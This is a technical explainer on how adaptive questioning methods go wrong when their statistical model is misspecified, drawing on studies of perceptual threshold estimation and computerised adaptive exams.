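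Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes normal data with an unknown mean and a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, a 95% interval taken from the posterior contains the true mean in only 67% of repeated tests. If it is 0.5, the interval contains the true mean more than 99.9% of the time. Coverage approaches 0 as the real standard deviation grows and 1 as it shrinks. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) later proved versions of the theorem without the usual smoothness conditions for models whose log-likelihood is concave (has a single peak and no dips). These include the Rasch and Bradley–Terry models.

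An obvious remedy is to report the sandwich standard error instead of the posterior's own. For the parabola and the straight line, with 100 questions and noise of 0.1, the figures are:

| Questions asked | Slope b | Posterior standard deviation | Sandwich standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| Half uniform, half at x = 1 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| All at x = 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

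With random questions, the sandwich error is 1.6 times the posterior standard deviation, because the line misses the average answer at most values of x and those misses add to the scatter. When all questions are at x = 1, the line passes exactly through the average answer there, so only noise remains and the sandwich error equals the posterior standard deviation.

Mixing in random questions exposes some of the misfit, but the interval is then centred on 0.94, which is still almost 12 sandwich standard errors from 0.75. The sandwich formula estimates how much the result would vary if someone repeated the test with the same mix of questions. It doesn't measure how far that result is from the one a different mix would give.

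### Settling on a value fixed by the questions, or on none

Asking more questions may not help. The estimate may settle on any of several values, depending on which questions the program asks. The program may never ask about some regions, or it may take longer to recover from an error than the test lasts.

The slope of 1.0 is an example of an estimate determined by the questions. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* describes the general pattern for people who act on a wrong model. In equilibrium, a person takes the best action given their belief, and that belief is the best fit to the results of the action. If behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. For a questioner, the equivalent is a parameter value that best fits the answers to the questions the program asks when that value is its estimate. At b = 1 the program asks x = 1, and b = 1 fits the answers at x = 1 perfectly.

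The condition "if behaviour converges" matters because beliefs can fail to converge even when the questioner doesn't choose the questions. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set of values. If that set has more than one value, the posterior may keep moving among them forever.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two possibilities, 25% heads or 75% heads, which are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the odds of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 1,000 tosses, heads or tails will typically be ahead by about 25, which gives odds of hundreds of billions to one in favour of one false value over the other. If the tossing continues, the favoured value will still switch again and again.

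Choosing the questions can produce a different kind of oscillation. Suppose a program has two candidate values for θ and two questions it can ask:

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of yes if θ = 1 | 1% | 50% |
| Chance of yes if θ = 2 | 50% | 1% |
| Respondent's real chance of yes | 20% | 20% |

When θ = 1 is ahead, question A has the higher expected information gain, because a yes would multiply the odds of θ = 2 by 50. A no would roughly halve them. The respondent says yes 20% of the time, so the answers to A favour θ = 2 on average. Once θ = 2 is ahead, the program switches to question B, and the answers to B favour θ = 1, so the program never settles.

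The questioner can appear to have settled, though. Starting from even odds, five noes in a row to question A raise the probability of θ = 1 to 97%, which happens about a third of the time. A single yes then lowers it to 38%. A rule that stops the test at 95% would eventually report one of the two values, but which one would depend on chance.

*Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) describes a similar cycle in pricing, using an example from Nyarko (1991). A seller assumes that customers are equally sensitive to price at every price level, but they are insensitive at low prices and sensitive at high ones. The seller raises the low price after concluding that customers hardly care about price, then lowers it again after finding that they care a great deal at the high price.

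Fudenberg and colleagues added a middle price that provides no evidence about which theory is right but looks best when the seller is undecided. An impatient seller eventually stays at the middle price. A sufficiently patient seller never does, because it values information for future use. It keeps switching between the high and low prices, which prevents its belief from converging. These sellers choose prices for profit, so the result does not carry over directly to a program that seeks only information, but the example with questions A and B shows that such a program can cycle too.

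The share of time an agent spends on each action may settle even while its beliefs keep changing. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) proves this for a Bayesian who chooses between two actions by immediate payoff, under some conditions on the possible beliefs. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) notes that with more actions, the action sometimes fails to converge. So a stable query distribution is weak evidence that the estimate is stable and no evidence that it is right.

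### Several possible end points

Many adaptive tests look for the level at which a respondent says yes half the time. Consider a tracker that assumes a rising logistic curve with unit slope and always asks at its current estimate x of the 50% point. If y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, the estimate after question n moves by approximately

$$x_{n+1}-x_n\approx-\frac{4}{n}\left(y_n-\tfrac12\right)$$

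A yes lowers the next question and a no raises it. The 4 comes from dividing by 0.25, the units of information each question is supposed to provide, and the steps shrink because each new answer is weighed against all the earlier ones.

Now suppose the true curve rises through 50% at x = 1, falls back through it at 2.5 and rises through it again at 4. Just above 1, the respondent says yes more than half the time, so the tracker tends to move down, and just below 1 it tends to move up. The same happens around 4. Around 2.5 the directions are reversed, so the tracker tends to move away. If it starts well below 2.5, it usually ends near 1, and if it starts well above, it usually ends near 4. If it starts close to 2.5, the first few answers determine which of the two it ends near.

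Each run produces a confident result. After 100 questions the tracker has gained about 25 units of information under its model, so its estimate has a standard deviation of about 1/√25 = 0.2. A tracker that ends near 1 therefore places the other rising crossing 15 standard deviations away. Its recent answers are about half yes and half no, as the model predicts, so they don't contradict this. Most detection curves rise throughout, so the danger is greater with questions about preferences, where people may like a moderate amount of something better than a little or a lot.

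In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) confirmed theoretically that initial beliefs can determine the outcome for learners with a finite number of actions. They call an equilibrium uniformly strict if its action is the only best choice under all the beliefs that best fit the resulting data. For each such equilibrium, some initial beliefs lead the learner there with a probability as close to one as desired. Repeating a test from the same initial beliefs can therefore give the same answer every time and fail to reveal another possible outcome.

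The tracker is much safer if the true curve rises all the way, because there is then only one 50% point. The tracker tends to move down when it is above that point and up when it is below, even if the curve is not logistic or the assumed slope is wrong, so with enough questions it finds the point. Lord, who proposed adaptive exams in 1971, took the idea from a search method of this kind that Robbins and Monro had published twenty years earlier. The guarantee covers only the 50% point, so a program that uses a wrong slope to calculate where the respondent would say yes 90% of the time will still get that level wrong.

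### Regions never asked about

A program can also settle on a poor answer because it never asks the questions that would correct it. Dasgupta and Hsu described this problem in 2008 for programs that learn to sort cases into classes. These programs ask mainly about cases near their current dividing line between classes. A program that starts with a badly placed line may never ask about a whole cluster of cases, however many answers it collects.

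Suppose cases fall into four separate clusters along a scale. From left to right, the clusters hold 46%, 6%, 3% and 45% of all cases, and their correct answers are no, yes, no and yes. The program can draw only one line, answering "no" for cases to the left of it and "yes" for cases to the right. The best place for the line is between the first and second clusters, where only the third cluster is misclassified and the error rate is 3%.

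A few initial answers from the large outer clusters may instead lead the program to place its line between the third and fourth clusters. It then asks about the cases closest to the line. Those on the left are all noes and those on the right are all yeses, so every answer agrees with the line. The program never asks about the second cluster, and its error rate stays at 6%. A handful of random check questions could reveal the problem, since about one in 17 would come from the missed cluster.

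In this example, the program asks questions where its model predicts the greatest uncertainty, but the prediction is wrong. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) illustrates the same weakness with a search for two objects that emit a signal. The program measures the signal at one point on a map at a time, choosing each next point by expected information gain. With accurate measurements, it concentrated its search around both objects. But when some measurements were corrupted and the model did not allow for this, the program misjudged where further measurements would be useful. It explored the map poorly and failed to locate the objects.

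### Recovery too slow for the length of the test

In *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, Chang and Ying (2009) proved that when the model is right, an adaptive exam that chooses the most informative question at the current estimate of ability eventually converges to the right value. Even so, the estimate may be far from that value when the test ends.

Under the Rasch model, if questions are available at every difficulty, the estimate converges to the true ability with a variance of 4/n, where n is the number of questions asked. The variance would be the same if the examiner had known the ability in advance and matched every question to it. If only some difficulties are available, the estimate still converges, but its variance depends on the available questions.

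For the two-parameter model, Chang and Ying also require the discrimination a of every question to stay between two fixed positive limits. The lower limit ensures that information keeps accumulating. If the discrimination of the k-th question were 1/k, the total information could not exceed 0.41 units, even in an endless test.

The upper limit is more surprising, because highly discriminating questions are usually considered the best. But they are informative only when their difficulty is close to the candidate's true ability. A question with a discrimination of 10 would provide 25 units of information if the current ability estimate were correct. If the true ability is one unit away, it provides only about 0.005 units, while a question with a discrimination of 1 would provide about 0.2.

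Chang and Ying construct a case in which the estimate of a candidate's ability never recovers from a bad start. The k-th question has discrimination k³, and the starting estimate is more than 2.6 units below the candidate's ability. There is a positive probability that the candidate gets the first stretch of questions wrong and every later one right. The estimate then keeps rising, but in steps so small that it always stays more than one unit too low. The response model is exactly right, so the failure comes entirely from the choice of questions. No real exam has questions of unlimited discrimination, and Chang and Ying recommend saving the most discriminating questions for late in the test.

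For the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, the equation for the maximum-likelihood estimate can have several solutions. The convergence proof for this model therefore uses an approximate equation that can have only one. All these theorems assume that the exam's model describes the candidate correctly.

A wrong slope can slow the tracker down badly even on a curve where it is certain to succeed. If the program assumes a slope a and the true curve has slope s at its 50% point, the tracker's steps are 4/(an) times the gap between the answer and one half. Near the 50% point, the average error then shrinks in proportion to

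$$n^{-s/a}$$

If the assumed slope is correct, an average error of 1 after ten questions falls to about 0.1 after 100. If the true curve is only a quarter as steep as assumed, the error falls only to 0.56, and reaching 0.1 would take about 100,000 questions. With an assumed slope of 1, the reported standard deviation after 100 questions is 0.2 in both cases, so the estimate from the shallower curve is off by nearly three standard deviations on average. Exam candidates' estimated ability can rise similarly slowly after careless mistakes on the first few questions.

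Random questions do not guarantee a quick recovery either. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a regression in which the true average was zero everywhere. About half of the data points were noisy, and the rest lay exactly at the origin. The models ranged from a flat line to complex curves, but all assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The flat line gave the right averages and had substantial prior probability, but as the sample grew, the posterior shifted to increasingly complex models that predicted badly.

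Grünwald and van Ommen say this happens because a posterior predicts with a mixture of models. A mixture of poor curves can assign higher probabilities to the observed data than the best single curve does, and Bayes' rule gives more weight to curves that produce those higher probabilities, even when the average predictions are worse. When they instead used a single large model with penalised coefficients (Bayesian ridge regression), the posterior did eventually concentrate on the best-fitting values, but it needed a sample "incomparably larger" than a correct model would have required.

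These findings are consistent with the theorems on wrong models, which guarantee convergence to the closest value only under stronger conditions than correct models need. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave like their simulated data. Their data were drawn at random, so an adaptive program whose model is wrong about the noise would have this problem in addition to any caused by its choice of questions.

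## How large are the errors in adaptive measurements of perception?

Perception researchers measure these errors mostly by simulation, because only a simulated respondent has a known true threshold. Depending on which assumption is wrong, the estimated threshold can be off by a few per cent, more than three times too high, or meaningless.

### What each method takes for granted

QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, estimates only the threshold. The experimenter fixes the slope, the guess rate and the lapse rate in advance. After each answer, the program updates its posterior over the threshold and presents the next stimulus near its current estimate. ZEST, a later variant, works the same way but uses the mean of the posterior as its estimate.

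The psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, estimates the threshold and the slope together. It presents the stimulus that is expected to give the most information about both.

| Method | What it estimates | What the experimenter fixes |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST, ZEST | Threshold | Slope, guess rate, lapse rate |
| Psi | Threshold and slope | Guess rate, lapse rate |
| Psi-marginal | Threshold, with or without slope, while allowing for uncertainty about the lapse rate | Guess rate |

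*Fitting the psychometric function* attributes the efficiency of adaptive methods to assumptions like these and notes that researchers have rarely checked them. QUEST assumes a fixed slope, so its response model is wrong for every respondent whose slope differs from that value.

### Why the answers cannot settle the lapse rate

Wichmann and Hill recommend letting the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.06 when fitting the curve. They tested this on simulated two-choice experiments, each with six blocks of trials, using seven arrangements of stimulus levels. The bias from ignoring lapses depended heavily on the arrangement, and they concluded that letting the lapse rate vary corrects it with little loss of precision.

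Prins tried to reproduce this result in 2012. The abstract confirms that assuming a zero lapse rate causes significant bias when respondents do lapse. But significant bias in both threshold and slope remained after Prins freed the lapse rate in the way Wichmann and Hill suggest. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins writes that the bias was especially strong when an adaptive method had chosen the stimuli, and that freeing the lapse rate afterwards can make it worse.

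The reason is that several quite different curves can fit the same answers. Palamedes Toolbox's *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a page from the makers of a curve-fitting package, simulates 3,000 two-choice trials, 600 at each of five stimulus levels between −1 and 1. The simulated respondent never lapses and has a threshold of 0 and a slope of 1. The best-fitting curve has a threshold of −0.29, a slope of 1.27 and a lapse rate of 0.066. The two curves predict these shares of correct answers:

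| Stimulus level | True curve | Best-fitting curve |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 63% | 63% |
| 0 | 75% | 76% |
| 1 | 87% | 86% |
| 4 (not tested) | 99% | 93% |

The true and fitted curves differ only at levels the experiment didn't test. After 3,000 trials, the posterior for the lapse rate was hardly narrower than the prior. Fifty trials at level 4 would have been more useful, because the true curve predicts an average of about 0.5 errors in those trials and the fitted curve predicts three or four.

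Psychophysicists call such easy trials "free trials". Once the experimenter has fixed the lapse rate, the chance of an error on a very easy trial is the same whatever the threshold and slope, so the trial's expected information gain is practically zero. Psi therefore leaves out the trials that could show that its lapse rate is wrong. Estimating the lapse rate from the data after the test cannot make up for the missing answers.

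An adaptive method could instead estimate the lapse rate as a third target, but Prins objects that it would then spend many trials on a number that nobody wants to know. The psi-marginal method, which Prins proposed in 2013, avoids this. It keeps a joint posterior over the threshold α, the slope β and the lapse rate λ, but it averages over λ before it measures uncertainty:

$$p(\alpha,\beta\,|\,\text{data})=\int p(\alpha,\beta,\lambda\,|\,\text{data})\,d\lambda$$

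The method then picks the stimulus expected to leave the least entropy in this distribution. An easy trial provides information only about the lapse rate λ, so it helps estimate the threshold α and slope β only if the posterior links them to λ. Without that link, the method would not choose an easy trial. In the Palamedes example the link is strong, because higher lapse rates go with lower thresholds and steeper slopes. An answer that rules out high lapse rates would also rule out low thresholds, so an easy trial would be worth running.

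The experimenter can also treat the slope as a nuisance parameter. In Prins's simulations, the method then chose different stimuli and estimated the threshold more precisely but the slope less precisely.

The Palamedes page also suggests estimating one lapse rate from all the conditions a person completes, or analysing many people together so that each person's estimate draws on the others. Both approaches use more answers to estimate each lapse rate, but the page still recommends including some easy trials.

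### Inattentive children

Lapses matter most with respondents who find it hard to concentrate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* cites a study of 350 schoolchildren aged 7 to 12 who had to tell apart tones of different pitch. On average, they got 19% of the easy "catch trials" wrong, whereas trained adults rarely lapse on as many as 5% of trials. If the children guessed between two options whenever they lapsed, they were inattentive on about 38% of trials. A fitted lapse rate capped at 0.06 cannot describe such a child, however many easy trials the test includes. Researchers who compare children with and without dyslexia, for example, may then mistake a difference in attention for a difference in hearing.

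Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, measured these errors in 70 children aged 6 to 9 and 19 adults. On each trial, participants saw two patterns of moving dots and said which moved faster. One pattern always moved at 1.5 degrees of visual angle per second (°/s). The threshold was the extra speed at which participants answered correctly 70.7% of the time. Each person did the task with QUEST, with a staircase and with fixed stimulus levels in random order, and each version included 16 catch trials. QUEST assumed a lapse rate of 2% and the same slope for everyone.

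The researchers computed two thresholds from the QUEST trials. One was QUEST's own final estimate, and the other came from a curve they fitted to the same answers afterwards, letting the slope vary freely and the lapse rate vary up to 0.1. For the 70 people with usable data, QUEST's estimate averaged 1.75 °/s and the fitted curve's averaged 0.93 °/s. For the staircase, the usual estimate (the average of the points where the staircase changed direction) was 1.29 °/s, close to the fitted curve's 1.20 °/s.

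Nobody knows these people's true thresholds, so Manning and colleagues also simulated a child with a true threshold of 0.97 °/s who answered a given share of trials at random. They ran each method 2,000 times at each lapse rate. The table shows how far each method's own estimate exceeded that of a curve fitted to the same answers:

| Share of random answers | QUEST | Staircase |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.19 °/s | 0.06 °/s |
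| 40% | 2.57 °/s | 0.56 °/s |

Thresholds from the fitted curves were much less sensitive to lapses. They rose by only 0.18 to 0.26 °/s, depending on the method, when the simulated child's random answers increased from 0% to 25% of trials. Most of this rise may not be a fitting error, because a child who guesses on a quarter of the trials needs a larger speed difference, by about 0.16 °/s with these settings, to get 70.7% of all answers right.

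More simulations showed that the gap without lapses was mostly due to the slope that QUEST assumed. QUEST's own estimate was far more sensitive to lapses than the fitted curve's, whatever slope the researchers gave QUEST. Fitting a curve helped even when they fixed its lapse rate at zero or replaced the catch trials with ordinary adaptive ones. Manning and colleagues suggest that it helped because the curve's slope can be adjusted to match the respondent's.

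Manning and colleagues found that fitting a curve reduces the bias, which is consistent with Prins's finding that some bias remains. They also added random variation to QUEST's stimulus values, so their fit was based on answers to a wider range of stimuli than a standard adaptive test would provide.

The results from real children are less alarming than the simulation at 40%. About half of the participants made no errors on the catch trials, and most of the others made only one or two. Participants who made errors had higher thresholds, but the researchers found no sign that the effect was larger with QUEST than with the other methods. They estimate that, with fitted curves, random answers on 25% of trials would account for only about a quarter of the difference between adults and the youngest children.

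Sixteen catch trials are also too few to measure one person's attention. A child who guesses on 10% of trials has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right.

### Assuming the wrong slope

People differ in slope as well as in threshold. In *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues (2020) tested 260 children and adults on stereo vision, the ability to see depth from small differences (disparities) between the images in the two eyes. They described the slope by its inverse, the spread. A spread of 1 means that nearly all of the curve's rise occurs over a tenfold increase in disparity. The spreads ranged from 0.03 to 3.5, with averages between 1.0 and 1.3 in the three experiments.

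The researchers then simulated a 30-trial version of ZEST, using their participants' fitted curves as respondents and trying 19 fixed values for the assumed spread. Assuming too steep a curve generally did more harm than assuming too shallow a one. Most earlier studies they review also found this, and it fits the slow recovery of a tracker that assumes too steep a curve. But assuming far too shallow a curve also increased the error. The best spread was about 1.7 for a two-choice task and 1.5 for a four-choice task, between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the spreads in the population.

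ZEST with this fixed spread did better than more flexible methods, particularly in tests of fewer than 30 trials. The flexible methods included versions of psi, psi-marginal and a form of ZEST that allows for uncertainty about the slope. In a four-choice task with 20 to 30 trials and no prior knowledge of the slopes, the psi methods overestimated thresholds by 38 to 45%, so their estimate of a 100-arcsecond threshold would typically be about 140 arcseconds. ZEST with the fixed spread had an average error of 0.2%. By 200 trials, every method's bias was negligible.

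Assuming a wrong but sensible slope can thus do less harm than trying to learn the right one from very few answers. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the spread using the same people whose curves they then used to compare the methods. They also excluded 45 of the 260 participants because the logistic curve did not fit their answers or gave parameters outside a preset range. The simulated respondents therefore all followed a curve of the shape that the methods assumed.

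Fitting a curve of the wrong shape may affect the threshold less than the other parameters. In simulations reported in *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2005), it distorted every parameter except the threshold.

The ranking changes in longer tests. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated tests of 60 to 120 trials and found psi-marginal more precise than ZEST with a fixed spread of 2. This version of psi-marginal targeted the threshold, treated the slope as a nuisance parameter and fixed the lapse rate. It was about as precise after 60 trials as psi was after 120. All the adaptive methods had a median bias below 1% when the simulated people's curves rose throughout, as the methods assumed. The simulated people's lapse rates never exceeded 3.5%, so the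 comparison provides little evidence about inattentive respondents.

### Reluctance to say yes

In a two-choice task, a person must pick an option even when unsure. In a yes–no task, cautious people say yes only when fairly certain, so they appear less sensitive than they are. A standard staircase that always presents a stimulus cannot distinguish caution from poor eyesight, and raises the intensity in both cases.

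Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, tested a correction on 74 people and analysed data from 69. Participants reported whether a briefly shown checkerboard contained grey circles. The classic staircase always showed circles, and it lowered their contrast after two detections in a row and raised it after each miss. The corrected staircase showed checkerboards in blocks of ten, five of them without circles. It adjusted the contrast according to accuracy, defined as the average of the share of circles detected and the share of empty checkerboards correctly rejected. Each staircase ran for 200 trials and aimed at 70% correct.

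Participants then completed 100 new trials at each estimated contrast, half of them without circles:

| | Classic staircase | Corrected staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Circles detected | 77% | 52% |
| False alarms on empty checkerboards | 8% | 11% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 71% |

The participants tended to say no, so the classic staircase set the contrast too high for the intended accuracy. It would set the contrast too low for people who tend to say yes. Almost half of the classic thresholds produced an accuracy of 90% or more in the new trials, compared with 7% of the corrected ones.

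Much of the 13-point gap, however, comes from the two staircases' different targets. The classic staircase is set so that people detect about 70% of the circles. Someone who detects 70% of them with 8% false alarms has an accuracy of 81%, even if the staircase works perfectly.

The correction is also only partial, because accuracy depends on caution. A person who says yes to 70% of the circles and 30% of the empty checkerboards has an accuracy of 70%. A more cautious person who says yes to 45% of the circles and 5% of the empty checkerboards also has an accuracy of 70%. But d′, the standard measure of sensitivity in signal detection theory, is 1.05 for the first person at that contrast and 1.52 for the second. The corrected staircase would accept the same contrast for both, although the cautious person sees the circles better.

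Including empty trials was not enough on its own. When Tarasi and colleagues added them to a test with fixed contrast levels and fitted a curve to the results, accuracy in the new trials was still 84%. They did not test QUEST or other Bayesian methods, but a Bayesian program that includes no empty trials and treats every "no" as a failure to see the stimulus would face the same problem.

### Curves that rise and then fall

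All the methods above assume that a stronger stimulus never makes a correct answer less likely. Stereo vision violates this assumption, because people lose the impression of depth when the disparity becomes too large. For some people this happens at only 480 arcseconds. Chopin and colleagues cite a study of pitch perception in people with cochlear implants that discarded 15% of its data because performance did not rise steadily.

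Chopin and colleagues simulated people whose performance rises with disparity and then falls back to chance. They compared fixed stimulus levels with ZEST, psi, psi-marginal and two variants that adjust the range of thresholds they consider as the test proceeds. They ran each method 2,000 times for each of 13 thresholds. When the methods assumed a curve that only rises, the median bias exceeded 4,000% for every method, and doubling the number of trials from 60 to 120 hardly helped.

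The researchers counted any threshold above 1,300 arcseconds as stereoblindness, the inability to see depth from disparity, and set it to 1,300. Under this scoring, a method that declared every simulated person stereoblind would have an average bias of about 4,400%, so the 4,000% figure means that the methods mostly classified people with working stereo vision as stereoblind. The adaptive methods began with twelve fixed trials, starting at 2,500 arcseconds, where many of the simulated people could only guess. A program built on the assumption that performance always rises with disparity treats failures at such large disparities as strong evidence of a very high threshold. The resulting error is more severe than settling on the wrong one of several possible end points.

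When Chopin and colleagues let the assumed curve fall again after its peak, the median bias dropped below 5% for every method. For people whose curves only rise, the extra flexibility did not worsen psi-marginal's estimates in tests of 120 trials.

The flexible curve made it harder to recognise people who answered at random. Such a person has no measurable threshold, so the researchers counted it as a miss when a method reported one below 1,300 arcseconds. With curves that only rise, every method missed fewer than 1.1% of random responders. With curves that could fall, three methods missed more than 21%:

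| Method | Random responders missed |
|---|---|
| Fixed stimulus levels | 56–63% |
| Psi, and its variant with an adjustable range | 21–34% |
| ZEST, psi-marginal, and its variant with an adjustable range | About 4% after 60 trials, 0.15% after 120 |

A likely reason is that when the curve can fall, guessing at large disparities has two possible explanations. The person may be stereoblind, or may see depth only at small disparities. Only questions about small disparities can distinguish the two.

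Psi and psi-marginal used almost the same response model in this comparison. The main difference was that psi chose stimuli to learn about the threshold and both slopes, while psi-marginal chose them to learn about the threshold alone. This difference was enough to cut the share of missed random responders from more than one in five to about one in 25 or fewer.

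## How well do adaptive exams cope with careless errors and badly modelled questions?

Adaptive exams give fairly stable results when the model is wrong about a minority of their questions. They are more vulnerable to wrong answers that have little to do with ability, such as a strong candidate's slip on the first question or a string of guesses when time runs out.

### Why an early mistake lasts

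Suppose a candidate's true ability is 3, far above the average of 0, where the exam starts. The candidate misreads the first two questions and gets both wrong. The program lowers its estimate of the candidate's ability and picks easier questions, which provide little information about someone this strong. Under the Rasch model, a question three units below a candidate's ability provides 0.045 units of information, compared with 0.25 for one at the candidate's own level.

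The scoring equation shows how fast the estimate can recover. With u = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the maximum-likelihood estimate under the two-parameter model is the ability θ at which

$$\sum_j a_j\,\big(u_j-P_j(\theta)\big)=0$$

Each right answer pulls the estimate up with a force of a(1 − P), each wrong answer pulls it down with aP, and the estimate settles where these forces balance. Once the estimate is well above the two missed questions, P is close to 1 for both, so each mistake pulls down with almost its full force. A right answer to a question at the current estimate pulls up with only half its full force, and this pull weakens as the estimate rises. The estimate can therefore climb only as fast as new right answers make up for the weakening pull of the old ones.

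If the candidate gets everything right from the third question on, the estimate eventually rises by about 0.31/a units per question, where a is the discrimination. Rising from −1 to 3 takes roughly a dozen questions with a discrimination of 1, and about 25 with a discrimination of 2. If the model also allows a 20% chance of guessing right, each right answer raises the estimate less. The same rise with a discrimination of 2 then takes more than 30 questions, and many adaptive exams are no longer than that.

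Late in an exam, the many earlier answers also limit how far the estimate can rise. Linacre (1998), in *CAT*, charted how much a candidate can still gain by getting every remaining question right. Someone who is one unit below the pass mark after 160 questions gains only half a unit by answering the next 40 correctly. In an exam of at most 100 questions, someone who is one unit short after 70 can no longer pass.

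### What the four-parameter model changes

With its ceiling d set to 98%, the four-parameter model leaves room for a 2% lapse rate, which the simpler models lack. From the scoring equation that Jian, Dai and Deng (2021), in *The robust estimation of examinee ability based on the four-parameter logistic model*, set out, the downward force of a mistake, if there is no guessing, becomes

$$a\,\frac{P\,(d-P)}{d\,(1-P)}$$

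The first two columns of figures below compare the force of a mistake with and without this allowance, for questions with a discrimination of 1. The last column gives the upward force of a lucky guess under a model with a 20% guess rate.

| Distance between question and estimated ability | Mistake on an easier question, no lapses allowed | Same mistake, 2% lapse rate | Lucky guess on a harder question, 20% guess rate |
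|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

When a question is six units too easy, the four-parameter model expects a mistake about 2.2% of the time, and nearly all of those mistakes are lapses. Such a mistake is therefore weak evidence about ability, and the model's allowance for lapses cuts its force from 1.0 to 0.11. At three units, the allowance removes less than a third of the force. The reduction depends on the distance multiplied by the discrimination, so a question three units too easy with a discrimination of 2 counts as six units too easy.

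The table also shows why lucky guesses do less harm than careless errors. The usual model for multiple-choice exams has a guess rate but no lapse rate. It therefore gives less weight to a weak candidate's surprising success, but makes no allowance for carelessness when a strong candidate unexpectedly gets a question wrong.

Rulison and Loken (2009), in *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up*, found this asymmetry in simulated adaptive exams. They made some candidates miss the first two questions and others get them right, regardless of ability. High-ability candidates who missed both were still considerably underestimated after 45 questions, while low-ability candidates who got both right gained much less. A four-parameter model with the ceiling fixed at 0.98, combined with a less informative prior, let the estimate rise faster and reduced the error. This combination worked slightly better than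 starting the exam with less discriminating questions, an approach close to what Chang and Ying recommend.

The prior may be a large part of why adaptive exams cope with careless errors. A bell-shaped prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 pulls an estimate of 3 downwards with a force of 3, as much as three careless mistakes. Doubling the standard deviation cuts that force to 0.75.

*Guess Again* (2011), a study from the organisation behind the GMAT business-school exam, used data from a live adaptive exam to simulate strings of right answers at different points in the exam. It described the idea that the first questions matter most as a myth. That fits the last column of the table, but the study did not examine the effect of wrong answers, which is what is in dispute.

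### The dispute over early mistakes

In 2011, Green published a rebuttal to Rulison and Loken's paper in the same journal, *Applied Psychological Measurement*. Green argued that the same thing happens in non-adaptive tests that use item response theory, so the cause is the scoring, not the adaptive choice of questions. Green also argued that very proficient people rarely miss questions of middling difficulty, so analysing only those who did creates a "bias" through selection. Green's last point was that the penalty for one error on an otherwise perfect record looks large partly because the ability scale is stretched at its ends, where a single answer can separate widely spaced scores.

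Green is right about the scoring. The force of a mistake depends on the question and the estimated ability, by the same formula however the program chose the question. The mistake shifts the final estimate by roughly its force divided by the test's total information. In a fixed exam of 30 Rasch questions with difficulties spread evenly from −3 to 3, the total information for a candidate of ability 3 is about 2.5 units, so a mistake on a question of average difficulty lowers the estimate by about 0.38 units of ability. If at least half the questions in an adaptive exam of the same length are near the candidate's level, the total is 3.75 units or more, and the same mistake lowers the estimate by about 0.25 at most. The adaptive exam does worse only if it is too short for the estimate to recover.

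The point about selection is also correct on average. Under the Rasch model, a candidate of ability 3 misses two questions of average difficulty in a row about once in 440 attempts, or once in 230 if we add a 2% lapse rate. The average loss across all strong candidates is therefore tiny. But a candidate who did misread two questions still gets too low a score, and the rarity of such cases doesn't help that candidate. Jian and colleagues likewise consider the underestimate a fault of the simpler models, regardless of its statistical significance.

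How much the four-parameter model helps in practice is less clear. Gören, Kara and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Aberrant Responses on Ability Estimation in Computer Adaptive Tests*, simulated 2,600 candidates with abilities from −3 to 3 and marked their first answer, or their first two, as wrong. Each model had its own bank of 300 questions. The exam stopped either after 30 questions or once the standard error fell below 0.30. The table gives the average error in the ability estimate:

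| Answers marked wrong at the start | 30 questions, three-parameter | 30 questions, four-parameter | Until precise, three-parameter | Until precise, four-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.007 | −0.010 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| One | −0.110 | −0.086 | −0.140 | −0.104 |
| Two | −0.132 | −0.128 | −0.099 | −0.102 |

Gören and colleagues conclude that the four-parameter model is more robust, but their figures support this mainly when candidates make a single mistake, in which case strong candidates benefited. With two mistakes, the models perform almost equally well. In the exams that ran until the estimate was precise, one mistake did more harm than two, which suggests that chance variation or details of the set-up matter about as much as the choice of model.

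Work on real exams gives similar results. According to Jian and colleagues, Barton and Lord, who introduced the model in 1981, rescored thousands of students on four exams using ceilings of 0.99 and 0.98 and judged the changes too small to matter. Loken and Rulison (2010), in *Estimation of a four-parameter item response theory model*, found that scores from the different models correlate almost perfectly, but that the wrong model's confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should at the high and low ends of the scale. The choice of model therefore has little effect on how most candidates rank, but a larger effect on how far one can trust an individual score near the top.

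Adaptive exams add a difficulty because they usually don't let candidates return to earlier answers. In *The Effect of Review on Student Ability and Test Efficiency*, Lunz, Bergstrom and Wright let 220 students review and change their answers at the end. Ability estimates before and after the review correlated at 0.98. Review therefore changed little for the group as a whole, though one or two students could still have had large corrections.

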